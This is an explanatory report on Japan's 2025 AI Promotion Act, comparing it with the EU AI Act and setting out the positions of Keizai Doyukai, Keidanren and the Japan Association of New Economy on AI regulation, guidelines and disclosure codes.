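# Keizai Doyukai and Japanese business positions on the 2025 AI Promotion Act

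## What the AI Promotion Act requires and how it differs from the EU AI Act

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law specifically on artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025 as Act No. 53 of that year. Its full official title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Act commits the state to promoting AI and obliges businesses to cooperate with the state's measures, but it carries no penalties. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, by contrast sets duties by level of risk and backs them with fines.

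Three Japanese business groups have given the government their views on AI rules. Keizai Doyukai, the Japan Association of Corporate Executives, was founded in 1946, and its members are individual executives. Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, speaks mainly for large companies and industry associations. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), led by Hiroshi Mikitani, speaks largely for internet and technology firms. The AI Promotion Act demands very little of companies, which is important context for judging the groups' requests. Since 28 October 2026, a Cabinet Office working group has been considering binding duties for providers of high-performance AI, so this may change.

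### Soft law, hard law and the case for a statute

Before 2025 Japan dealt with AI through soft law and through ordinary statutes that happened to cover it. Soft law consists of guidelines and codes that the state asks businesses to follow but, unlike the legal duties in hard law, cannot enforce. The main soft law on AI was the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries first published in April 2024.

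In July 2024 the government set up an AI study group under its AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, to consider whether this was enough. The council and study group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), compared rules backed by penalties with voluntary guidelines. Penalties let the authorities compel compliance, but they can slow the growth of the field they cover, and legislators need time to define their scope. Guidelines can adapt quickly to the technology and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill. The group added, without offering data, that Japanese companies are generally thought to be careful about compliance, so a new rule might make them hold back more than it requires. It also argued that a statute without penalties can still discipline companies because it writes their responsibilities down. It concluded that the state should regulate by law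 only where voluntary efforts cannot be expected to suffice.

The government gave two reasons for legislating, citing figures in the Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill, *AI法案 概要*. The first was that Japan lagged in AI investment and use. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024 put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $0.7 billion in Japan, which ranked twelfth. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 56% in China and 46% in the United States. Among companies, 47% in Japan used it at work, against 85% in the United States.

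The second reason was public unease. In KPMG's 2023 *Trust in AI* study, 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, and 77% thought that AI needed regulation. KPMG surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries. According to the study group's *中間とりまとめ（案）*, the December 2024 draft of its report, Japan's confidence in existing rules was the lowest of all, while its support for regulation was in the middle. The Cabinet Office compared the 77% with lower figures for the United States, Germany and China, which makes Japanese support for regulation look more unusual than it was.

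Officials linked public unease to the case for a law without enforceable rules in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), a January 2025 paper that explained the draft to the government's legal vetting bureau. They argued that unease was a major cause of low AI use, so reassuring the public would promote AI. They cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The poll fits their argument, but the results would look the same if hopeful people were simply quicker to try AI.

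Business was involved from the start. The study group included an NEC specialist who led a Keidanren working group on international strategy, and it held hearings with companies such as Google, Meta and the telecoms group NTT. During a four-week consultation on the draft report, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 comments and 38 organisations sent another 340, according to the study group secretariat's *意見募集結果* (2025). JANE was one of the organisations. According to the Cabinet Office's *議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the final meeting on 4 February 2025, many organisations wanted to avoid excessive investigations and certification, and wanted rules consistent with those abroad. One member, unnamed in the minutes, said that the business world wished to support the report. The meeting approved it with edits that the secretariat said left the substance unchanged.

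The government submitted the bill on 28 February, and the House of Representatives passed it on 24 April, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The House of Councillors, the upper house, passed it on 28 May. The ruling bloc supported the bill, as did the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025). The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, when its first two chapters took effect. The remaining chapters, on the AI Basic Plan and the headquarters that drafts it, took effect on 1 September, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026).

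### What the articles require

The Act has 28 articles, most of which give tasks to the state. Japanese Law Translation publishes the government's English version as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025).

Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" in two parts. The first covers technology needed to substitute artificially for human cognition, inference and judgement. The second covers technology for information systems that use the first kind to process input and produce output. Officials mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but in the Cabinet Office's briefing they interpreted the second part to include chips that speed up training, tools that clean data, and watermarks that identify AI-made content. Because the Act does not punish people, this loose definition mainly widens the range of things the state may support.

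Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Japan is to maintain its own capacity for AI research, which the article links to national security, and make its AI industry more competitive. Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to everyday use, and Japan is to seek a leading role in international cooperation. Under paragraph 4, the state must take measures such as ensuring transparency, because AI developed or used for wrongful purposes or by improper methods can facilitate crime, data leaks and copyright infringement. As an example of a wrongful purpose, the Cabinet Office cited training a model on virus-writing data so that laypeople can produce malware. Its example of an improper method was an employee typing customers' details into a chatbot without knowing who will receive them.

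Article 7 is the main provision for companies. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business in some other way, so it applies to a bank that buys a chatbot as well as the firm that built it. These businesses are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) need only endeavor to cooperate. Officials chose the stronger wording for businesses because businesses bring the technology from research into society.

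The Act does not list the measures with which a business must cooperate. The international law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) took them to include following guidelines and taking part in government surveys. It also reported that the responsible minister had told the Diet that the duty extends to foreign companies. Article 7 combines elements of hard and soft law, because it imposes a statutory duty that the state has no means of enforcing.

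Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The government did so on 19 December 2025 with a document known for short as the appropriateness guideline. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* summarises the guideline's general advice as matching precautions to risk, involving the people affected, governing AI across its whole life cycle and responding quickly when risks change. The guideline also makes more specific recommendations for government, businesses and the public, none of them binding. Officials had reasoned in January that non-binding guidance would satisfy the international norms because those norms do not require states to use compulsion.

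The consultation on that guideline lasted a week and drew 377 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要*, some commenters wanted technology that identifies AI-made content to be compulsory, while others warned that tracing the owner of every piece of training data would obstruct innovation and wanted the matter left to businesses. One Asia Lawyers advised companies not to treat the lack of hard law as permission to do nothing, since this guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business, last revised in March 2026, serve as the working standard.

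Article 16 is the part of the Act closest to supervision. It directs the government to follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and work out countermeasures. Based on the results, the government gives businesses and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The article gives officials no power to enter premises, compel a company to hand over documents or order it to change a product.

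Article 18 requires an AI Basic Plan, which the prime minister must put to the cabinet for decision and then publish. The government adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. White & Case reports four policies in it: faster use of AI, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and a lasting shift towards an AI society. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 shows the priorities more clearly. It allocates 502.7 billion yen to AI, including 455.9 billion for development and 1.1 billion, about 0.2%, for governance. The plan is up for revision at least once a year, and the cabinet adopted a second one on 14 July 2026.

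Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy serve as deputies, and every other minister is a member. It drafts the plan and coordinates policy across ministries. It may ask companies for help when it finds a particular need, but it cannot license, inspect or fine anyone.

Supplementary Article 2 requires the government, without setting a deadline, to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures that prove necessary.

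### Penalties and public naming

The Act sets no fines or other penalties for businesses. Other laws still apply to AI use, and the study group cited past prosecutions, including those of a person who used generative AI to write a computer virus and a fraudster who used it to invent female characters and extract money. The group also matched AI risks to existing laws: the Civil Code and product liability law for malfunctioning self-driving cars, copyright law for imitated illustrations, and privacy law for personal data in training sets. It listed no existing law for the risk that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a wide range of tasks at a human level).

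In April 2026 the government submitted a bill to revise Japan's privacy law. It would ease the use of personal data for compiling statistics, including for AI development, and fine businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations (Jiji Press, *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators*, 2026). The Diet enacted the revision on 10 July, and it should take effect within two years of promulgation (Jiji Press, *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*).

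News coverage overstated how clearly the AI Promotion Act lets the government publicly name offenders. In January 2025, officials said the bill would let the government publish the names of businesses behind malicious cases, without penalties or improvement orders (Jiji Press, *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り*, 2025). On the day of enactment, Tuoi Tre News reported that the law included a provision for this, but the law has no such clause. Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025) discussed the reported power under "necessary measures" in Article 16, a phrase the firm considered broad. The Cabinet Office's January briefing gave public alerts, policy studies and reviews of existing systems as examples of "necessary measures", and did not mention naming.

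According to Taylor Wessing, the government told the Diet during deliberations that it would give administrative guidance to businesses that use AI maliciously, or warn the public about harmful AI services by type or by name. A power to name companies as a sanction, however, depends on a generous reading of three words at the end of Article 16.

### What the Diet asked for besides the text

On 27 May 2025, a day before the final vote, the upper house's Cabinet Committee attached a resolution of 20 points to the bill. Such resolutions set out what legislators expect of ministers but are not legally binding. In the first point of its *附帯決議* (2025), the committee asks the government to promote research and development from the standpoint of AI alignment, meaning work to make AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. The lower house's Cabinet Committee had already used the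 same sentence in its *附帯決議* (2025) of 24 April.

Point 13 of the upper house resolution asks officials to protect trade secrets and not to impose excessive burdens or disclosure on businesses they investigate. Point 14, however, asks the government to study effective measures for overseas companies and for companies that do not follow guidance, and then to act on the findings. Under point 19, if new risks appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle, the government should consider regulation whose strictness varies with the risk. The EU uses this method, so the Diet was already contemplating the possibility of stricter rules on the day it approved the AI Promotion Act.

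### The EU AI Act compared

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans the riskiest uses, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems before sale, requires disclosure for some others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which many products run. According to the study group's summary, providers of these models must keep technical documentation and disclose information about training data. The heaviest duties fall on models that pose systemic risk, for example because their training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The group doubted that size was a good measure, because developers had begun to produce highly capable models that did not depend on scale.

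Keidanren submitted an opinion on the EU's draft in 2021. The EU has since delayed parts of the law through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment moved those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which the European Commission said would apply from 2 December 2026.

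| | AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote AI research and use; improve citizens' lives and the economy | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights; support a single market for trustworthy AI |
| Who is bound | Mainly the state; businesses must cooperate with its measures | Providers, deployers (organisations that use AI), importers and distributors, including foreign firms that sell into the EU |
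| Prohibited uses | None | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, inferring emotions at work (with narrow exceptions), nudification apps and others |
| Duties before market entry | None | For high-risk systems: risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No special duties | Documentation and training-data disclosure; above 10^25 operations, also model evaluation and incident reports |
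| Regulator | None; a headquarters under the prime minister coordinates policy | National authorities; the European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Maximum fines | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in each pair. Articles 99 and 101 of the EU AI Act set these limits.

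### One product in two cities

Suppose a Tokyo company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and that it has one customer in Tokyo and another in Paris.

In Tokyo the seller needs no approval under the AI Promotion Act and has no test to pass. The seller and its customer are both businesses under Article 7, so both must cooperate if, for example, the government surveys the use of AI in hiring. The appropriateness guideline also contains advice for both. If the software marks down applicants with disabilities, the government can investigate under Article 16, advise the seller and perhaps warn the public about the product. Any legal liability would come from other laws. The study group listed labour law, the Civil Code, privacy law and the law against disability discrimination as covering bad hiring decisions by AI. A seller that also handles recruitment on the employer's behalf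 may need a licence under the Employment Security Act. Businesses have found it hard to tell when a seller needs one, and in June 2026 the Cabinet Office's *対応状況* (2026), a progress report on rules that obstruct the use of AI, listed clarifying this among the planned reforms.

The same software is high-risk in Paris because Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some tools that perform only narrow tasks, but not those that profile people, as software that ranks applicants does. From 2 December 2027 the seller must run a risk-management system, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the product against the Act's requirements, which it can do itself. It must then affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The French employer must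 assign competent staff to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

The high-risk duties do not apply in Paris until that date either, though EU data-protection law already restricts fully automated hiring decisions. The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work is also in force, and the European Commission interprets it as covering job candidates. Selling a module that scores nervousness in video interviews would therefore expose the seller to the highest tier of fines in Paris, while the AI Promotion Act would not prohibit its sale in Tokyo.

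## What Keizai Doyukai has asked for on AI

Keizai Doyukai has mostly asked the government to help Japanese companies adopt AI and invest in it. Its clearest statement on regulation is a short opinion from April 2023, two years before the AI Promotion Act, in which its chair called for minimal rules that target harmful uses rather than the technology itself. His successor submitted opinions to a government council while the Diet was considering the bill, but they do not mention it. The association made its most detailed requests on AI in a growth strategy of 26 November 2026, and most of them depend on budgets and laws other than the Act.

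### An association of individual executives

Eighty-three business leaders founded Keizai Doyukai to help rebuild Japan's economy after the Second World War, according to the World Economic Forum's *Keizai Doyukai*. It now has nearly 1,500 members from about 1,000 corporations, according to *Japan Association of Corporate Executives*. A federation such as Keidanren has to find positions that its member companies and industry associations can accept. Keizai Doyukai's members do not formally represent their employers, which probably makes it easier for the association to say things that some companies dislike. In *第35回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025), for example, its then chair, Takeshi Niinami, asked the government to abolish subsidies that keep alive companies that would otherwise close. An association of individuals may also have less reason to comment on draft rules clause by clause.

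Keizai Doyukai's members study subjects in committees and task forces and draft proposals, which become the association's formal positions once finished. The Kansai Keizai Doyukai, an independent sister body in western Japan, says it drafts proposals the same way. Keizai Doyukai's chair also submits opinions to government councils, signed with his title and the association's name. These opinions are official too, but they are only a few pages long and do not show how much the members debated them. A chair's remarks to reporters carry less weight.

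Niinami, who then headed the drinks company Suntory, was Keizai Doyukai's chair when the Diet passed the Act. He resigned on 30 September 2025 over a police investigation into supplements he had bought, according to Jiji Press' *Keizai Doyukai Picks IBM's Yamaguchi as Chief*. The post was vacant until Akio Yamaguchi, the president of IBM Japan, took over on 1 January 2026. On his appointment, Yamaguchi said he hoped to propose policies that use technology to improve people's well-being. This was a personal remark and did not mention regulation.

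### Opinions on AI from 2023 to 2025

On 25 April 2023, Niinami's predecessor, Kengo Sakurada (2023), gave the government the association's view of generative AI in *第17回新しい資本主義実現会議にあたっての意見*. He argued that growth comes from the free ideas of companies and researchers, so the state should keep regulation to a minimum. He thought Japan should regulate only uses of generative AI with socially undesirable intent, rather than adopt the broad rules some countries were considering. He also asked for a published survey of how companies were using the technology, so that the public could debate which purposes were unacceptable and companies could copy one another's best ideas.

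Regulating how AI is used has clear advantages. A rule against scams still lets people use the same model to draft contracts, and it does not go out of date when a new model appears. But a test based on intent misses unintended harm, such as when hiring software marks down disabled applicants though nobody meant it to. The AI Promotion Act's principles are slightly broader because they mention improper methods as well as wrongful purposes. The binding duties that the government began to consider in October 2026 would depend on what an AI system can do, regardless of its user's intent, which is hard to reconcile with Sakurada's principle. However, he wrote two chairs ago, and the association's current leaders may hold a different view.

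Niinami treated AI mainly as an answer to labour shortages. In *第25回新しい資本主義実現会議 提出資料* (2024) he wrote that services make up about 70% of Japan's GDP and that AI was expected to improve efficiency more there than in other industries. He wanted the government to raise the minimum wage to 1,500 yen an hour within three years and publish a roadmap towards 2,000 yen. He reasoned that companies would invest in automation if they could foresee higher labour costs.

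Keizai Doyukai is not on the Cabinet Office's list of organisations that commented on the AI study group's draft report in December 2024 and January 2025. Its absence proves little, because Keidanren, which was represented in the study group, is not on the list either.

Niinami then submitted three opinions that happened to fall close to steps in the bill's passage:

- **27 February 2025, the day before the government submitted the bill.** In *第31回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025) he named AI, robotics, quantum computing, fusion energy and biotechnology as fields in which Japan should concentrate its efforts, so that other countries would find it indispensable.
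- **23 April, the day before the lower house passed it.** In *第33回新しい資本主義実現会議に対する意見* (2025) he said that no international rules on the use of AI were in place and that Japan should take the lead in making them. He asked the government to update the privacy law to promote AI use, and to coordinate policy on AI, chips and energy for the sake of national security. He also wanted quick action on cybersecurity, including information sharing and cyber insurance, which he thought needed no new legislation.
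- **6 June, nine days after the Act passed.** Niinami said Japan was far behind the United States and China in humanoid robots and AI. He asked for early targets for research and deployment, and for regulatory reform to attract private investment. The government's AI Strategy Council had discussed the new Act with Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba four days earlier, according to its minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025).

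None of the three mentions the bill or the Act, so these records contain no Keizai Doyukai position on it. They leave out press conferences and some committee proposals, where the association may have commented. Its silence here is not a sign of support and may simply reflect the council's agenda, since the April meeting was about investment in people, start-ups and science. In the month the Act passed, the association also published a formal proposal on science, *科学技術立国として再興するために* (2025), which dealt with Japan's research strength and its shortage of people with doctorates.

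Some of Niinami's requests resemble later policy, though this does not show that he influenced it. The Act commits Japan to seeking a leading role in international cooperation on AI, and in July 2026 the Diet eased the privacy law for AI development.

### The growth strategy of November 2026

A task force led by a vice chairman of the trading house Sumitomo Corporation drafted Keizai Doyukai's growth strategy. *経済同友会が「成長戦略」提言* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the strategy aims to double nominal GDP per person, from 5.19 million yen in fiscal 2024 to 10.37 million in fiscal 2040. The association calculates that this would require an additional 288 trillion yen of inflation-adjusted output and base pay rises of about 3.5% a year.

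In the strategy, AI is both a field for investment and a source of strain on labour, power and computing. The association named six fields in which Japan should concentrate investment, including physical AI, which controls machines such as robots and vehicles. It asked the government to review rules that make it harder for companies to adopt AI and robots. Because computing capacity is short, it also wanted data centres set up with government involvement and a share of capacity reserved for domestic industry.

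The association expects AI to push up electricity demand sharply, so it asked the government to plan power plants, grids and computing together. It had cited the same expected rise in electricity use to argue for nuclear power in a separate proposal. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), that proposal called for more efficient and predictable regulatory reviews.

Finally, the association wanted a stronger central body to carry out the strategy across ministries, with promoting AI among its tasks. It gave the example of a data centre that fails to attract investment because it is built without matching power supply, regulation or finance. Companies would also have to send information and staff to the central body.

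### The case for predictable demand

The association holds that growth is a task for private business and presents the document as a private-sector growth strategy. It asks executives to invest where returns exceed the cost of capital, raise wages faster than inflation and restructure weak businesses. It blames Japan's low domestic investment on the lack of an industry-by-industry demand outlook that would make it rational to build in Japan. Before investing in a country with a shrinking population, a company needs to believe that its market will last, the business can expand and returns are reasonably certain.

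Suppose a company is considering a factory for robots that lift patients in care homes. It may need ten years to recover its costs. It must judge whether care homes will have money to buy the robots and whether staffing rules will let a robot take over part of a carer's work. The lack of fines in the AI Promotion Act doesn't help it judge either. If the state promises to buy the first thousand robots and sets a date for changing the staffing rules, the factory may become worth building without a permanent subsidy. The strategy includes tools of this kind, such as public procurement and offtake contracts, in which a buyer commits to buying a product before it exists.

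Adoption figures give the argument some support. Japanese companies were far behind American ones in using generative AI when Japan had no AI law, so strict AI rules cannot explain the gap. Use is still low in industries short of workers, at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). These figures do not show how much is due to uncertain demand and how much to old sectoral rules, tight budgets or a lack of skills, but the association's requests address all of these to some extent.

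Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said at the anniversary party that she strongly sympathised with the strategy's stance, but she had already adopted much of its reasoning, so her sympathy is weak evidence that the association changed government policy. In June 2026 she blamed weak investment on excessive austerity and on supplementary budgets that companies could not predict from year to year, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *経済財政諮問会議・日本成長戦略会議合同会議* (2026). She also presented a roadmap meant to draw 10.5 trillion yen of public and private investment into physical AI by fiscal 2040.

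The strategy's figures do not show that predictable demand would deliver the growth. Of the 288 trillion yen, 86 trillion is business investment, a number the association reached by using the government's investment target for 2040. The calculation shows how much companies would have to invest for GDP per person to double, but not whether they would invest that much.

Guaranteed demand also moves risk from companies to taxpayers, who would pay for robots that nobody else wants or for reserved computing capacity that goes unused. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that growth is the private sector's job. The association's best reply is that the state should take on only the early risk that deters private investors, which is how it describes the role of public investment funds. For computing capacity, the government would also have to decide which companies count as domestic industry.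 For example, IBM Japan, whose president chairs the association, is a subsidiary of an American company.

### Which requests the Act can serve

The Act's aims match the association's. The Cabinet Office's (2026) translation of the second AI Basic Plan lists population decline, insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages among the problems that AI should help to solve. However, the Act sets aside no money and changes no rules in other fields.

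| Request | What the Act provides | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Review of rules that hinder AI and robots | A plan and a headquarters that can coordinate ministries | Changes to the rules of each sector, such as care or transport |
| Data centres with government involvement | A general duty on the state to develop computing facilities | Budgets, sites, power and grid connections |
| Computing capacity reserved for domestic industry | Promotion of shared use, but no reserved share | Funding and a test of who qualifies |
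| A stronger central body | A headquarters under the prime minister, for AI policy only | Authority over energy, finance and regulation as well |
| Investment in physical AI | A plan that can make it a priority | Multi-year budgets, tax measures and public procurement |

The government has started on several of these through other measures. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office was already tracking rules that obstruct the use of AI. On 6 November Takaichi announced a special account to support investment in fields important to economic security, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *日本成長戦略会議* (2026). The government would borrow against expected gains from the Bank of Japan's sales of exchange-traded funds, so that it could commit money early and make investment more predictable. She had also made senior officials in every ministry responsible for the growth strategy. This arrangement is closer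 than the AI headquarters to the central body the association wants, because it also covers power and finance.

### Safety and liability

The association has said little about the harm AI might do. Sakurada wanted rules against malicious use, and Niinami wanted better cybersecurity. 日本時事新聞's account of the growth strategy covers topics from pension funds to construction wages, but includes no request about AI safety, liability for accidents or the AI Promotion Act.

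This is a weakness even on the association's own reasoning, because how certain returns are depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. If a lifting robot drops a patient, the victim might sue the manufacturer, the software developer or the care home. Until it is clear who is liable, insurers will find the risk hard to price, and care homes may put off buying. A binding rule that settled liability could make demand more predictable.

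Seven members of the government's regulatory reform council took a similar view in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* in June 2026. They too wanted faster reform to promote investment in AI, but they argued that modernising regulation includes creating or tightening rules where the risk warrants it. They also asked for legal predictability for businesses that develop or use AI, and for stronger enforcement to keep competition fair.

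Keizai Doyukai could answer that the Civil Code and product liability law already cover robot accidents, and that a hasty AI rule might assign responsibility to the wrong party. This answer is reasonable for a lifting robot with a known manufacturer, but less convincing for a general-purpose model that many companies build into their products. It also does not address a loss of human control over advanced AI, for which the government's study group listed no existing law.

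## Keidanren and the Japan Association of New Economy on AI rules

Keidanren and JANE have both asked for AI rules that rest mainly on voluntary effort, with as little new law as possible. Keidanren sets out its views in broad strategies, and its most detailed comments on an AI law are about the EU's. JANE sent the Japanese government at least six submissions on AI between January 2025 and June 2026. It supported the approach behind the AI Promotion Act but has since complained that non-binding documents can burden companies much as a law would. Both groups also want the government to relax much older laws that reserve certain work for lawyers and other licensed professionals.

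### Keidanren on the EU's draft law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and Keidanren responded that August in *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021). Keidanren shared the aim of trustworthy AI but found the definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI so vague that they might deter investment in Europe. It wanted any new legal rules kept to the minimum necessary.

Keidanren wanted confirmation that shops using cameras to study how customers move around, without identifying anyone, would not be carrying out "remote biometric identification". It also wanted the ban on subliminal techniques to cover only deliberate use, because advertisements and games can have such effects unintentionally. The draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", and Keidanren asked for a realistic standard that companies could prove they had met. The final law requires error-free and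 complete data only "to the best extent possible".

Keidanren also opposed placing the burden solely on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. It argued that a provider should not be liable if a customer put its product to a prohibited use without the provider's involvement. This is reasonable, since a provider often cannot see what happens after a sale. But Keidanren went further and wanted to limit providers' duty to warn users to risks the providers had foreseen. That rule would let a provider disclose less if it looked less carefully for risks.

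Keidanren thought the proposed fines were so large and broad that they would make companies too cautious. It did not reject penalties altogether, but wanted them to reflect the type of breach, the gain from it and any malice. It also opposed letting authorities inspect source code, and pointed out that the Japan-EU trade agreement prohibits demands for it.

### Keidanren since 2023

By October 2023, Keidanren no longer treated whether to use AI as an open question. In *AI活用戦略Ⅱ* (2023) it called using AI and responding to its risks inseparable. It wanted "appropriate discipline" for uses that affect human life, human rights or the shape of society, and no excessive limits on other uses. Keidanren's approach would allow more regulation than Keizai Doyukai's principle of the same year, because Keidanren's does not depend on the user's intent. Developers, service providers and users would each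 have defined responsibilities.

Keidanren also asked for a single top-level body to direct AI strategy, instead of the separate projects ministries were already running. The AI Promotion Act later created such a body under the prime minister. On copyright, Keidanren wanted clearer guidance on the provision that lets developers train AI on protected works, and a way to share profits with copyright owners.

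Keidanren appears to have published no proposal on the 2025 bill or the resulting Act. In January 2026, it gave a government working group on regulatory reform a list of its AI proposals in *生成AI等を用いたリーガルテックサービスの普及促進について* (2026). The list runs from the 2023 strategy to a December 2024 long-term vision and includes nothing on the Act. Keidanren may have felt little need to comment publicly because it was represented in the study group that designed the law.

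Keidanren's 2026 statements are more general. In *科学技術立国戦略* (2026), published in May, it warned that misused technology can cause war damage, inequality, confusion over information and threats to national security. Its *ANNUAL REPORT 2026* names AI, semiconductors and robots as fields for more public and private investment.

### JANE on the plan for a law

On 23 January 2025, JANE gave its views on the study group's draft report in *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書*. It wanted soft law as the basis, combined with the minimum necessary hard law. It argued that penalties might discourage research, so the government should make the rules effective through "certain duties or responsibilities" instead. JANE accepted that officials would need to investigate companies to deal with bad actors, but wanted a clear threshold for investigations, set after hearing from industry.

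The final Act was close to this, but that is weak evidence of JANE's influence, because the draft was already similar. JANE labelled each of its comments as agreement or opposition, and only two were opposition, one on certification and one on licensed professions. On certification, JANE said that schemes unique to Japan had often added costs and kept start-ups out, and it doubted that any body could judge advanced AI competently.

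Although JANE asked for less regulation on some points, it suggested that the government consider requiring AI services to tell consumers that they are using AI, as in the EU. It also wanted the government to lead the public towards agreement on which uses are improper, and to protect companies from unexpected liability until then.

### A week to comment

The government consulted on the appropriateness guideline twice in late 2025. The first round, on outlines of the guideline and the AI Basic Plan, ran from 21 to 27 November. JANE supported promoting AI and making it safer, according to its summary, *Submission of Comments on the "Draft Outline"* (2025). JANE wanted the plan to convey a stronger sense of crisis because, it said, Japan had lost the competition in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too. It also asked for tax breaks for AI investment. Under the guideline's outline,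 businesses were to show "consideration" to the owners of data. JANE wanted wording that businesses could act on, such as "providing information within a reasonable scope".

The government published a summary of the comments on 5 December and opened a second consultation, on the full draft. JANE replied on 11 December. It backed the principle that each organisation should decide what proper use requires, given its AI and its role. But it argued that the government needed industry's cooperation if it was relying on voluntary effort, and that about a week was too short to gather companies' views. JANE asked for about a month in its *Submission of Comments on the "Draft Guidelines"* (2025).

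In its full comments, JANE explained why the time mattered. It said the government had not explained how the November comments had changed the text. One footnote referred readers to a web page that would list relevant norms in future, so nobody could yet assess the list. In a new passage, the government asked businesses to develop technology such as watermarks for identifying AI-made content and to use it where necessary. JANE questioned adding this during so short a consultation. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires at least 30 days for comments on regulations, but JANE acknowledged that this consultation was voluntary. The government issued the guideline eight days after JANE replied.

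JANE also wanted lighter expectations for companies that build services on other firms' models, because many are small and control little of the technology. But it asked for stronger wording on security and privacy, citing the EU AI Act to argue that businesses should use the "latest" protective technology.

### The "comply or explain" code

JANE objected more sharply a month later, when the Cabinet Office's intellectual property office consulted on a draft code for generative AI. The code used "comply or explain", a method from corporate governance in which a company either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

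The first principle was that companies should publish information about their models, training data and measures to protect intellectual property. The other two were that they should answer inquiries from people preparing legal action or from users of AI-generated content. Either group could ask, for example, whether a company had collected training data from a particular web address.

The draft stated that it took account of the purpose of the AI Promotion Act. In its comments of 26 January 2026, JANE asked which article of the Act the draft was based on. The Act provides for the appropriateness guideline but not for a disclosure code of this kind.

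A start-up might sell a contract-drafting tool built on another company's model without knowing what data the developer used. It could not publish the details or answer an inquiry about them, but it could still comply with the code by explaining this. JANE worried that investors and customers would treat the explanation as a sign of bad faith, which could make the voluntary code compulsory in practice. It noted that Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had begun to cover AI governance in its guidelines.

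JANE also compared the inquiries with a lawsuit, where a judge decides which documents one side must give the other and can protect trade secrets. Under the code, the person asking would only have to promise not to use the answer for anything else. If that person broke the promise, the company might have no way to recover its losses. JANE wanted the code to leave document disclosure to the courts and let companies refuse inquiries that would expose their know-how.

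This is the strongest part of JANE's case. A law passed by the Diet has to define who is bound and what they must do, and a company can challenge an official order in court. A company that loses an investor because it declined to follow a code has no such order to challenge.

Some of JANE's other arguments are weaker. It claimed that the code contradicted the Diet's non-binding resolution on the Act, but the passage it cited on excessive burdens concerns businesses under investigation. JANE also argued that publishing a model's architecture would not help artists, who mainly want to know whether developers used their work. Yet it wanted companies to be free to refuse inquiries about specific web addresses, even though such inquiries are one of the few ways an artist could find out.

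JANE supported the code's exemption for tools used only inside a company. It asked that listed companies be allowed to use their existing governance reports, and that companies that follow the code receive benefits such as preference in government contracts. It also thought companies could have been more flexible if officials had talked to them before publishing the draft.

### Licensing laws as barriers to AI

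Article 72 of the Attorneys Act bars non-lawyers from handling legal matters for payment, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. For a company selling legal AI, this law is a greater constraint than the AI Promotion Act, though JANE does not rank the two.

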